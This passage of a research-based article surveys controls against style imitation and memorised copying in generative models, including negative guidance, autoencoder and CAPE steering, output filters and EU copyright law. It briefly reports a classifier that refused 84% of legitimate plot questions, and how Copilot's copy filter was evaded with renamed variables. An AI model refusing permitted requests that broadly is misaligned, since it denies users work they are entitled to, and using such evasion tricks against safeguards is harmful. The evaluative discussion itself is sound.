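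The push also depends on how far apart the two predictions are, so negative guidance is weakest against the requests closest to what it should block. Suppose one number in the prediction is 12 for the prompt and 10 for the unwanted style. With a weight of 7.5, the guided value is 10 + 7.5 × 2 = 25. If the prompt's value is 10.1, the guided value is only 10.75, which is close to the prediction for the unwanted style. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls this "guidance collapse". If a user types only the artist's name and the negative prompt is the same name, the difference is zero and the formula returns the prediction for the artist's style.

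Raising the weight does not help, because the term it multiplies is zero. When Jain and colleagues raised the weight from 7.5 to 20 in a test on nudity, the share of one set of 95 specially constructed prompts that got past the control rose from 28% to 49%. Image quality on ordinary prompts also got worse.

Their own method, TraSCE, starts from *U*, the prediction with no prompt:

guided prediction = *U* + *s* × (*P* − *N*)

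If *P* and *N* are identical, the system now falls back on *U* and generates a picture of nothing in particular. TraSCE also adjusts the canvas when *P* and *N* are close, bringing them closer so that a disguised request ends up at *U* too. When they are far apart, the adjustment is close to zero. Generating a picture took 14.3 seconds with TraSCE and 5.5 seconds with an ordinary negative prompt.

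Jain and colleagues also tested suppressing the style of either Van Gogh or Kelly McKernan on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used GPT-4o to identify which artist each picture resembled. The table gives recognition rates in percent, which should be low for the suppressed artist and high for the others.

| Method | Van Gogh, suppressed | Other artists | McKernan, suppressed | Other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
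| None | 100 | 95 | 70 | 67 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 100 | 89 | 81 | 69 |
| UCE | 80 | 91 | 55 | 64 |
| Negative prompt | 47 | 83 | 25 | 65 |
| TraSCE | 41 | 85 | 10 | 66 |

These results contradict the earlier human ratings, in which ESD removed artists' styles far more thoroughly than a negative prompt did. GPT-4o may have recognised Van Gogh partly from his subjects, such as sunflowers, which ESD would leave in place. The percentages also seem to be based on 20 pictures or fewer, so the gap between 47% and 41% means little.

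In a separate test with 23 people and eight prompts, TraSCE received 46% of the votes for the picture that least resembled Van Gogh's style while keeping the requested content. SLD, an older steering method, received 36%, and ESD received 18%. This test is better evidence for TraSCE, though it still covers only one very famous painter.

Negative guidance can also affect people who never asked for the style. A constant weight pushes every picture away from loose ink outlines, even if the user wanted a photograph. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) shows that a constant weight can work poorly or fail completely, because the right strength depends on the stage of generation and on what the partly generated picture already contains. The paper's method keeps estimating how likely the picture is to contain the unwanted feature and adjusts the weight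 to match.

### Turning down features inside the network

Other methods change the network's internal activations. A single activation usually contributes to many unrelated things, so switching it off to remove a style would affect those other things too. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that helps to separate these contributions. It describes each set of activations as a mixture of a few "features" chosen from thousands, then rebuilds the activations from that description. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a brick texture or a butterfly.

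Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used one to suppress styles:

1. They generated pictures from 81,600 prompts covering 50 styles and 20 objects, and recorded the activations in one part of the network.
2. They trained the autoencoder on those recordings.
3. For each style, they looked for features that were much more active in pictures of that style than in others. If a feature made up 6% of all activity in cartoon pictures and 1% elsewhere, its score for "cartoon" would be 0.05.
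4. During generation, the autoencoder described the activations at every step, multiplied the chosen features by a negative number wherever they were unusually active, and passed the rebuilt activations on.

This made generation about 10% slower. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, compared SAeUron with two later autoencoder methods and several weight edits. SAEmnesia ties each concept to a single feature, and their own SAEParate trains the autoencoder to keep different concepts apart. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with its own image classifiers, which gave these percentages:

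| Method | Target style no longer recognised | Other styles still recognised | Objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| SAEParate | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 |

The autoencoders suppressed styles about as well as the weight edits and did much less damage to everything else. But the benchmark favors them because its styles have labels such as "Cartoon" and "Watercolor", its version of Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned on those styles, and the autoencoders were trained on them too. The illustrator's style would probably be new to the autoencoder, and Cywiński and Deja found that SAeUron was less accurate on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training.

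Features can also overlap. When Kim and colleagues used SAeUron to remove only dogs in a cartoon style, the removal also damaged flowers in that style. On the benchmark's measure of how well style survives such a narrow removal, SAeUron scored 17% and SAEParate 93%. The illustrator would need this kind of precision to block her badger without stopping a studio from using the style it had licensed from her.

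A classifier's failure to recognise a style doesn't show that the picture is any good. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2026) examined pictures for visible flaws, such as grey blobs, after four autoencoder methods had removed objects. An AI model found flaws in 43% to 61% of the pictures, compared with 1% or 2% without removal. The model may have undercounted. In a smaller sample from SAEmnesia, one of the four methods, people found flaws in 91% of the pictures, while the AI model found them in 40%. The paper attributes the flaws to the negative multipliers, which push activations well outside the range the network normally produces.

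Using the autoencoder only to find the object produced cleaner pictures. The method replaces the patches that contain the object with patches from elsewhere in the same picture, which cut the rate of flaws to between 8% and 23%. This would be harder to do with a style, because if the illustrator's ink outlines and washes cover the whole canvas, there are no clean patches to copy. In that case the method fills the patches with random noise.

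Cassano and colleagues did not measure flaws after style removal. Removing styles may cause fewer flaws than removing objects, since SAeUron uses the same multiplier, −1, for every style but needed individual tuning for objects. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that single features could suppress styles in newer image models too, but they warn that understanding a feature does not establish that it can control the output. When they tried to turn a dress red in one example, doubling a feature's strength brought the dress no closer to the request and nearly doubled the changes to the rest of the picture.

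### How CAPE isolates a style

CAPE, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed after finding that styles are spread widely across a network, needs no autoencoder. It compares what the model does with three prompts. One of the paper's examples uses these:

- Anchor: apples beside a jug, in the style of Van Gogh.
- Positive: a harbour with sailboats, in the style of Van Gogh.
- Negative: the same apples and jug, in the style of Maurice de Vlaminck.

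The anchor and the positive share a style, and the anchor and the negative share their content. CAPE runs all three through the model and records the activations for every patch of the canvas at the same layer and step. It then looks for directions, meaning particular combinations of activations, that vary together in the anchor and the positive but not in the anchor and the negative. Each direction *u* gets a score:

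score = *u*ᵀ*S u* ÷ *u*ᵀ(*B* + *λC*)*u*

The matrix *S* captures what the anchor and the positive have in common, and is their covariance matrix multiplied by its own transpose. *C* is the equivalent for the anchor and the negative, and *B* measures how much the anchor varies by itself. The researchers set *λ*, the penalty for shared content, to 0.2. A direction scores well if it stays active when the apples become a harbour, and badly if it only reflects the apples.

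Finding the best directions is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves without any training:

*S u* = *ρ* (*B* + *λC* + *εI*) *u*

The last term, *εI*, is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Each solution *u* has a number *ρ*, which equals its score except for the effect of that correction. CAPE keeps the 15 highest-scoring directions because a style combines colour, texture and brushwork.

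During generation, CAPE subtracts these directions inside self-attention, the part of the network where patches of the canvas exchange information. The network compares each patch's "query" with every patch's "key" to decide how much of that patch's "value" to mix in. CAPE changes the keys and values:

new key = key − *γ* × (the part of the key that lies along the style directions)

CAPE applies the same formula to the values but leaves the queries unchanged, because they have more influence on the layout. Changing the queries too weakened the style slightly more but harmed the picture's structure.

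If a value is (3, 4) and the style direction is (1, 0), the style component is (3, 0). A strength (*γ*) of 1 removes this component and leaves (0, 4). CAPE's minimum strength of 0.6 leaves (1.2, 4), and its maximum of 1.8 leaves (−2.4, 4). Strengths above 1 therefore reverse the style component, much as negative guidance pushes past the prompt.

CAPE sets the steering strength for each patch using a score of how strongly that patch responds to the style directions. A score of 0.2 gives a strength of about 0.62, and a score of 0.4 gives about 1.78, so the control works almost like a switch. CAPE steers a patch of swirling sky at nearly full strength and a patch of plain wall much less, but it steers every patch at least slightly.

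### The measures disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested CAPE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven artists, three prompts per artist and five random starting points per prompt, for a total of 105 pictures per method. The table shows CAPE and four of the seven methods they compared it with. ESD-x is the version of ESD that edits only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u edits the other layers. Higher is better in every column.

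| Method | Change in texture statistics | Change in style (CSD) | Drop in CLIP style score | Objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | **0.149** | 0.248 | 3.01 | **97.5%** |
| ESD-x | 0.097 | **0.366** | 4.30 | 93.4% |
| ESD-u | 0.115 | 0.235 | 2.67 | 93.7% |
| MACE | 0.108 | 0.274 | **4.88** | 97.3% |
| SPEED | 0.057 | 0.137 | 2.55 | 95.9% |

CAPE has the largest effect on texture, ESD-x on CSD, and MACE on the CLIP score. CAPE ranks third on both CSD and CLIP. The researchers suggest that CSD and CLIP respond more to changes in the picture's overall look, so a method can raise both scores by redrawing the scene. That is plausible, but the texture measure has a similar weakness. Like CSD in this test, it compares the picture before and after suppression, so any large change raises the score, whether or not the result has moved away from the artist's style.

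CAPE also scores best on a measure the researchers devised, which compares each result with another generated picture in the same style. None of these measures compares the results with the artist's real paintings, and the scoring was entirely automated. If the company promised the illustrator that it had suppressed her style, it could support the promise by choosing whichever measure made its method look best.

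A further test raises doubts about the three-prompt comparison. The full method lowered the CLIP style score by 2.7 points. Replacing the computed directions with random ones still lowered it by 1.7, so more than half of the effect seems to come from disturbing self-attention in any direction. Swapping the positive and negative prompts, which should have made CAPE target the content, lowered the score by 2.6. The researchers attribute this to heavy overlap between style and content inside the model. But if swapping the prompts makes almost no difference, CAPE isolates style much less cleanly than its design suggests.

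CAPE's clearest advantage is speed. A picture took 2.22 seconds with CAPE and 2.27 seconds without it, so any added time is too small to measure. Finding the directions beforehand took 81 seconds for one style and one prompt. That matters little if the company can reuse the directions for every request in that style. If it had to recompute them for each new subject, users would wait more than a minute for a picture.

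The researchers also adapted CAPE to FLUX and show sample pictures in which Van Gogh's swirling sky fades while the village below stays, but they give no scores. The adapted version differs considerably from the original. It works only during the first 20 of 50 steps, and most of what it subtracts is the plain difference between the model's responses with and without the style in the prompt. The pictures are therefore encouraging for steering on newer models, but weak evidence for CAPE's style directions.

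Neither the paper nor its supplement tests whether CAPE still works after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how a model represents a style, so directions computed beforehand may no longer match that representation. A company that let customers fine-tune the March model would have to check this itself and perhaps compute new directions for each customer's version.

### Knowing which style to suppress

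All these methods need someone to specify the style. CAPE weakened Van Gogh's style even when prompts disguised his name, but the researchers had already chosen him as the target. A service receives requests that don't identify which style to suppress. If it relies on a prompt filter to decide when to start steering, it won't steer when a nickname or description gets past the filter.

As with erasure, the illustrator's name is little use if the model has barely learned it. A negative prompt with her name would have little effect, and CAPE's anchor and positive prompts wouldn't share her style. Using a description of her work instead would also steer the model away from other illustrators who draw like her.

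Steering may only partly remove a style, even when the right one is chosen. Zhang and colleagues say CAPE may have more trouble with styles that depend on distorted shapes or composition than with those that depend on brushwork and colour. It might remove the illustrator's washes but leave her animals' very small feet, which her readers could still recognise.

The company wouldn't have to detect requests if it suppressed every opted-out style in every picture, but this soon becomes impractical. Jain and colleagues combine several targets by listing them in one negative prompt, and show examples with two. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder reads only 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so hundreds of names wouldn't fit. Giving each artist a separate negative prompt would mean running the network an extra time for each name at every step.

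CAPE would also run out of independent directions. It finds its directions in the first block of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which represents each patch with 320 numbers and so allows at most 320 independent directions. At 15 per artist, 22 artists whose styles did not overlap could use them all, leaving none for generating images. Real styles overlap, so the limit would come later, but each added artist would still take away something that other styles need. SAeUron handled six styles in sequence with little damage, which is promising but far short of a list with hundreds of opt-outs.

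Steering therefore makes most sense on a hosted model, where the operator can detect which artist a user wants and suppress only that style. Anyone running an open-weight model can skip steering, because negative guidance is a line in the generation program, a sparse autoencoder is a separate file, and CAPE's subtraction is a few lines of code. Kim and colleagues count easy removal as an advantage of autoencoder methods, and it is one for a company whose licences change.

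Publishing the steering tools could even help imitators. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that people could use their method to promote the content it was designed to block. With CAPE, someone would only have to change the sign of the strength. In the two-number example, a strength of −1 turns (3, 4) into (6, 4), which doubles the style component.

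## Checking outputs before they reach the user

An output filter examines the finished result, so the company can still check an image when a user misspells an illustrator's name, uploads one of her covers as a reference or fine-tunes a hosted copy of the model. The filter can also catch one of her characters appearing in an image when the user didn't ask for it.

A filter that checks outputs detects copies of a known work far more reliably than it recognises a style, even when the company has many examples.

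### Matching a known work

To find copies, the company could use fingerprints, the short codes that a registry would use to match opted-out works. One simple kind of image fingerprint works like this:

1. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. It compares each square with its neighbour on the right and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a code of 64 digits.
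3. The filter compares this code with the codes of protected works. If only a few digits differ, the new picture is probably a copy.

Compressing a picture barely changes which squares are brighter, so the code stays almost the same. Mirroring the picture changes most of the code, and a heavy crop may too.

Embedding search works better on such edits. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give edited copies of a picture similar lists. The filter calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of the matching numbers add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

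Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, used a copy detector of this kind, SSCD, to find duplicates among about a million pictures from LAION. They merged pictures with a similarity above 0.8, which left 511,921.

A copy detector may still miss the badger in a new scene. The company would need a separate program to recognize characters, and the one in Hoag and colleagues' test of image services was often wrong.

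Audio fingerprints typically record the pattern of a song's strongest frequencies, which survives compression and background noise. They are good at identifying a particular recording. But a generated song that borrows a melody and gives it a new singer and tempo is a different recording, so the filter would also have to compare the notes.

### What music services have promised

The AI song generators Udio and Suno have promised output controls since settling with record companies in late 2025. In October, Universal Music Group and Udio announced that Udio would keep users' songs inside a "walled garden" and add fingerprinting and filtering. Udio's chief executive said downloads would be unavailable, Newsday reported. Warner Music settled with Udio in November, and the two announced a platform with models trained on licensed and authorised music, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner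 Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025).

Suno limited downloads instead of ending them. In its November 2025 announcement with Warner, which Barchart republished, Suno said free-tier songs would not be downloadable and paying users would have monthly caps. The limits that took effect on 3 September 2026 were slightly looser. RouteNote lists 20 downloads a month for Pro subscribers, 60 for Premier subscribers and seven in total for free users. Music Business Worldwide notes that free users may keep those songs only for personal use.

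These limits apply to all songs, whether or not they resemble anyone's work. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains that they make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". That may help musicians whose work competes with large numbers of generated songs on streaming services, but it does not stop a user from making an imitation or recording it as it plays. Blocking downloads would help an image service even less, since anyone can take a screenshot.

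Gizmodo's *AI Music Startup Suno Is Adding a Watermark to Songs* reports that Suno's fingerprinting helps other music platforms identify songs made with Suno. It doesn't check whether those songs copy anything, as a copyright filter would. In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno says that it removes artists' names from prompts, replaces them with descriptions of the music, and screens uploaded audio and lyrics with outside companies such as Audible Magic and Musixmatch. Most of these measures apply to what users put in, so a song that resembles a protected one by accident could still get through.

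Suno's most thorough step was to replace its models. It launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that the company trained v6 on licensed Warner music and its own users' data. Suno could retire the old models because it hosted them on its own servers. If the illustrator's company did the same with the March model, it could retire that one too.

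### Copied text

Text filters can look for exact sequences of words. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe a simple version that checks a finished passage and makes the model try again if the passage is in the training data. This can fail when the model has memorised a passage so well that it keeps producing it. Their own method, MemFree, checks the text as the model writes:

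1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The filter checks whether this token would complete a sequence, for instance of ten tokens, that is in its index.
3. If so, the filter rules that token out and the model chooses another.

The index is a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally reports one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte text collection, it took up 1.6 gigabytes because the researchers stored only sequences that occurred more than once. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller index is reasonable because models are most likely to memorise repeated text, but it leaves out a little-known book that appears in the collection only once.

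Blocking exact copies still lets close ones through. With MemFree running, models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorised passage. GitHub's code assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with a training example. When Ippolito and colleagues gave it a prompt with French variable names, Copilot reproduced a famous function from the video game *Quake* with French names, and the filter missed it. When they counted close copies as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text.

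*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract an exact one. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained passages of copyrighted books from commercial language models despite the providers' safeguards.

A filter that looks for shorter matches will catch more of these copies, but it will also block ordinary phrases. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) says that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation. A five-word match such as "two cups on the table" could easily be a coincidence.

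Cooper therefore rejects the headline result of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the earlier experiment in which fine-tuned models appeared to reproduce 85–90% of some books. The figure came from counting matches of five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts may have revealed some of the wording. The objection is convincing, so the figure should not be used to estimate how much of a book a filter has to stop. Cooper accepts, however, that the longest passages in the experiment were genuine copies.

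To catch a paraphrase, a filter has to compare meaning. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, trained two language models to memorise five public-domain novels and tested three ways of stopping them from reproducing the books. They measured paraphrase with text embeddings, and set the threshold by comparing passages from the five novels with passages from five others. The similarity scores averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095:

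threshold = 0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

In theory, only one in 1,000 unrelated pairs should score higher than this, but up to four in 1,000 did in the researchers' calibration data.

The defence that did best on paraphrase was a classifier that read the model's internal activations and refused before the model wrote anything. On one of the two models, only one of 200 answers to questions about the plots scored above the threshold, but the classifier had refused 84% of the questions. The questions it was meant to block include requests to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula, which a student might well make. Alshehyari and colleagues conclude that suppressing paraphrase without such broad refusals is still an open problem.

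### How CSD learns to compare styles

A style filter has no exact sequence to look for. CSD, the style similarity score used in several of the experiments above, learns from examples instead. Somepalli and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. They searched the captions of 12 million LAION pictures for the names of artists, movements and materials. After removing copies, they had the 511,921 pictures mentioned earlier, with 3,840 different style tags.
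2. They took the image network from CLIP and trained it to give similar embeddings to pictures that shared a tag.
3. They also trained it to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same picture. They flipped, rotated and resized the pictures but did not blur or recolour them, as such training often does, because that would change the style.

The training error for two pictures that share a tag follows a standard form:

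error = −log [*e*^(*s*/*τ*) ÷ (sum of *e*^(*s*′/*τ*) over all the other pictures in the batch)]

Here *s* is the similarity of the matching pair, *s*′ is the similarity between the first picture and each of the others in turn, including its match, and *τ* is 0.1. If a picture scores 0.9 with its match and 0.3 and 0.1 with two unrelated pictures, the error is 0.003. If it scores 0.3 with its match and 0.5 and 0.1 with the others, the error is 2.1, and training adjusts the network to bring the matching pair closer together. The researchers added 0.2 times the error from step 3 to get the total.

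They then tested CSD on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists that they had not used for this training. For each of 16,006 works, CSD searched the rest for the most similar one. It found one by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for CLIP and less than 0.1% by chance. Many of its mistakes were understandable, such as confusing Monet with Sisley or Picasso with Braque. In another test, CSD did better than 30 people without special training at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth.

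CSD did much worse on generated pictures. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a painting in the style of" an artist, the closest picture in CSD's collection was tagged with the right artist's name only 24.5% of the time. With longer prompts written by real users, the rate fell to 5.7%, slightly below CLIP's. Some of these misses happened because the image model can't imitate every artist. Greg Rutkowski, a popular fantasy illustrator, scored low, and the researchers later learned that his work had reportedly been excluded from the model's training data.

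Somepalli and colleagues looked through generated pictures for 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. These thresholds need further testing before they are used in a filter. Pictures from the Blank Canvas adapters averaged well below 0.5, yet human judges usually preferred them to Stable Diffusion's imitations. The two studies may also have calculated their averages differently, which is another reason not to reuse one system's threshold for another.

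### Naming the artist behind a picture

*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of style recognition on generated pictures. The dataset contains 1.95 million pictures from four image generators, made with prompts that named one or more of 110 artists. Software had to identify the named artists from the picture alone.

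The researchers trained detectors on pictures for 100 of the artists and held out the other ten to test the detectors on unfamiliar names. Simple prompts were requests for "a picture of" something in an artist's style. Complex prompts came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and often included other styles and details.

The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion XL pictures for which each of three detectors identified the right artist. CSD looked for the most similar picture in a collection of labelled imitations. The prototypical network averaged each artist's real works and chose the artist whose average was closest, so it could add a new artist without retraining. The ordinary classifier could only choose from the artists it had been trained on.

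| Detector | 100 seen artists, simple prompts | 100 seen artists, complex prompts | 10 held-out artists, simple prompts | 10 held-out artists, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CSD | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | – | – |

The scores for held-out artists look better mainly because the detectors had only ten names to choose from. A working opt-out filter would have to choose from hundreds, with new names constantly being added.

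Complex prompts lowered accuracy sharply, partly because they produced weaker imitations. The benchmark counts the artist named in the prompt as the correct answer even if the name barely affected the picture. Failing to identify the artist in such a picture would matter little to the illustrator, who cares whether the picture looks like hers.

Accuracy also depended on the generator. On pictures from PixArt-Σ, the prototypical network identified only 40.8% of the seen artists with simple prompts and 12.6% with complex ones. Training on pictures from more generators did not help with a generator missing from the training data, so the company would probably have to retrain its detector whenever it released a new model.

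Prompts that named several artists were harder still. For these, Su and colleagues had each detector rank artists and gave it a score of 100 if the right names all came first. With simple prompts and seen artists, the prototypical network scored 77.6 for two artists and 61.9 for three. With complex prompts, those scores fell to 45.1 and 35.3. CSD, which was not trained on mixed styles, scored 13.2 for three artists with complex prompts.

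Mixing artists is common. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, 10.8% named several artists and 14.7% named one. But Su and colleagues found that adding an artist's name to a prompt often made no visible difference in two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. People who want an artist's style from these models may describe the style or use adapters instead, and the benchmark does not include pictures made with adapters.

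### Why most blocks could be mistakes

Even with a much better detector, most of the blocked pictures could be legitimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service produces 10 million pictures a day and 0.1% of them imitate protected styles. If its detector catches 90% of the imitations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it would block 9,000 imitations and 99,900 legitimate pictures each day.

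| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 imitations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,990,000 other pictures | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

Of the 108,900 pictures the service blocks, only 9,000, or about 8%, are imitations. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of the pictures that aren't imitations, while still catching 90% of those that are.

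The result depends heavily on how common imitations are. If they made up 5% of all pictures, the same detector would block 450,000 imitations and 95,000 other pictures, so about 83% of its blocks would be correct. The company could get closer to that accuracy by running the style check only when a prompt looks suspicious, but it would then miss accidental imitations and those requested through disguised prompts, which are what make an output filter worth having.

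Real detectors are less accurate than the one in the example. Su and colleagues also tested whether software could tell when a picture's prompt had named an artist whose work may still be in copyright. With complex prompts, the prototypical network caught 85% of these cases, and 70% of its flags were correct. That 70% is far higher than the example's 8% because 45 of the 100 artists in the test belonged to this group. The figures imply that the network wrongly flagged around a third of the other pictures. Those pictures were all made in a named artist's style, so ordinary photographs should cause fewer false alarms, but the rate would have to fall a long way to reach 1%.

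If the detector confuses the illustrator with similar artists, as CSD confused Monet with Sisley, its false alarms will mostly block people who work in the same tradition.

### Who sets the threshold

The provider normally sets the similarity threshold above which the filter blocks a picture, and outsiders may not know what it is. A lower threshold catches more imitations but also blocks more legitimate pictures. The provider has a commercial reason to set it high, because users whose pictures are blocked complain or leave, while the illustrator may never see the imitations that get through.

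The threshold for a match also has to become stricter as the list of protected works grows. Suppose an unrelated picture has a 0.1% chance of matching any one work on the list. If the filter checks it against 1,000 works and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To avoid this, the provider has to require a closer match for every work, so each artist's protection becomes a little weaker as others join.

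It would make sense to set separate thresholds for works and styles. The company could automatically block near-exact copies of the bridge cover, because mistakes would be rare. For style, it would be better to send only the strongest matches to a person for review. The company should also test the detector on pictures by similar artists before using it, since the detector is most likely to get those wrong.

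### The filter needs a copy to compare

To block copies of the bridge cover, the company needs the cover, or at least a fingerprint or embedding made from it. The illustrator could compute either one herself and send only that, if the company gave her the software. Otherwise she has to give her pictures to the company she asked not to use them, and do so again with every new book.

The artist's real pictures may not be the best references for a style filter. When Su and colleagues had CSD search real works instead of generated imitations, its accuracy for seen artists with simple prompts fell from 66.4% to 31.9%. The company might therefore build a better filter by having its model generate hundreds of imitations of her work. She would have to decide whether she wanted the filter's protection enough to allow those imitations.

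Some newer methods for text don't need a list of protected works while the model runs. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the internal features linked to copying. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs the main language model with a second one trained only on permissively licensed text, and limits how far the output can diverge from what the second model would write. This closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models, with little loss of fluency or factual accuracy.

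An image company could try something similar with a second model trained on openly licensed pictures. If that model had never trained on the bridge cover, copies of the cover would be less likely. The approach would be less reliable for characters, as CommonCanvas's Mickey Mouse showed.

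## What copyright law credits each control with

In the EU, the company cannot satisfy the illustrator's opt-out by filtering outputs that copy the bridge cover while it continues to train on her pictures, because the opt-out applies to the copies a developer makes to train a model. In the United States, she has no statutory right to opt out of training, but judges have counted output safeguards in developers' favour when deciding whether training without permission was lawful.

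### EU law starts with the copying

EU copyright law lets authors control reproduction, including temporary copies. To train a model, a developer usually downloads works, converts them to a standard format and feeds them to the network, which can create several copies of each work. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits those copies unless the rights holder has opted out. If a company copies an illustrator's pictures for training despite a valid opt-out, and no other exception applies, it infringes her copyright even if the model never generates an image resembling her work.

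Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes between possible infringement in training, in the model itself and in the model's output. An inference-time control affects only the output. Concept erasure might also address infringement in the model itself, if a court found that the weights contained a copy of an artist's work.

Her opt-out protects her less against the March model, which the company finished before she opted out. If the company had lawful access to her pictures, Article 4 probably permitted the copying. The article does not require a developer to edit or filter a finished model when an opt-out arrives later. Any control the company adds to the March model is therefore voluntary, except where the model's output would infringe her copyright.

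The AI Act follows the same approach. Article 53 requires compliance with opt-outs but sets no separate standard for outputs. A recital, which explains the act but creates no duties by itself, extends the expectation of compliance to models that companies train elsewhere and then offer in the EU.

The Code of Practice has a separate commitment on outputs. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. Both promises apply whether a signatory runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

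A signatory must keep both commitments, so it can't use an output filter instead of honouring opt-outs. The output commitment would cover a copy of the bridge cover, and perhaps the badger, but not a new picture that only shares the illustrator's style. Signing is also voluntary. When the code appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### An adviser's view of training

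The EU's highest court has its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice how to apply EU law. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow an advocate general's opinion but do not have to, and they had not ruled by early December.

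Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training, according to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that the publisher was relying on a special right over the "online use" of press publications, and that training is not an online use.

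In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) says that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He cautions that his views on hypothetical questions like this one are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

One objection to Szpunar's reading of the exception comes from the "three-step test", which limits exceptions to copyright. An exception must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. An illustrator could argue that the exception fails the last two requirements when a model competes with her for commissions. Szpunar concluded that the test does not call for a different interpretation.

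Szpunar attached two conditions to the permission to train, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar named robots.txt as a common method and thought even a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The Hamburg court had rejected an ordinary-language opt-out in the Kneschke case, but it was judging by the technology of 2021.

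The EU court adviser's opinion favours Google on training but goes against it on what Gemini does when a user asks a question. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for the company.

### Opting out of retrieval

With retrieval, the use that a rights holder wants to refuse happens when the service fetches web pages or takes stored copies from a search index to prepare an answer. A rule that makes the service skip the illustrator's website at that point is a direct remedy. The company does not have to retrain anything, and the rule can take effect for the next question. It would not cover copies of her pictures on other websites or affect anything the model had learned from her work in training.

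Szpunar considers retrieval an online use of press articles, but not every such use infringes. The press publishers' right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts in it. According to the Court's press release, he would ask whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and whether the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's form of expression that the user no longer needs the original.

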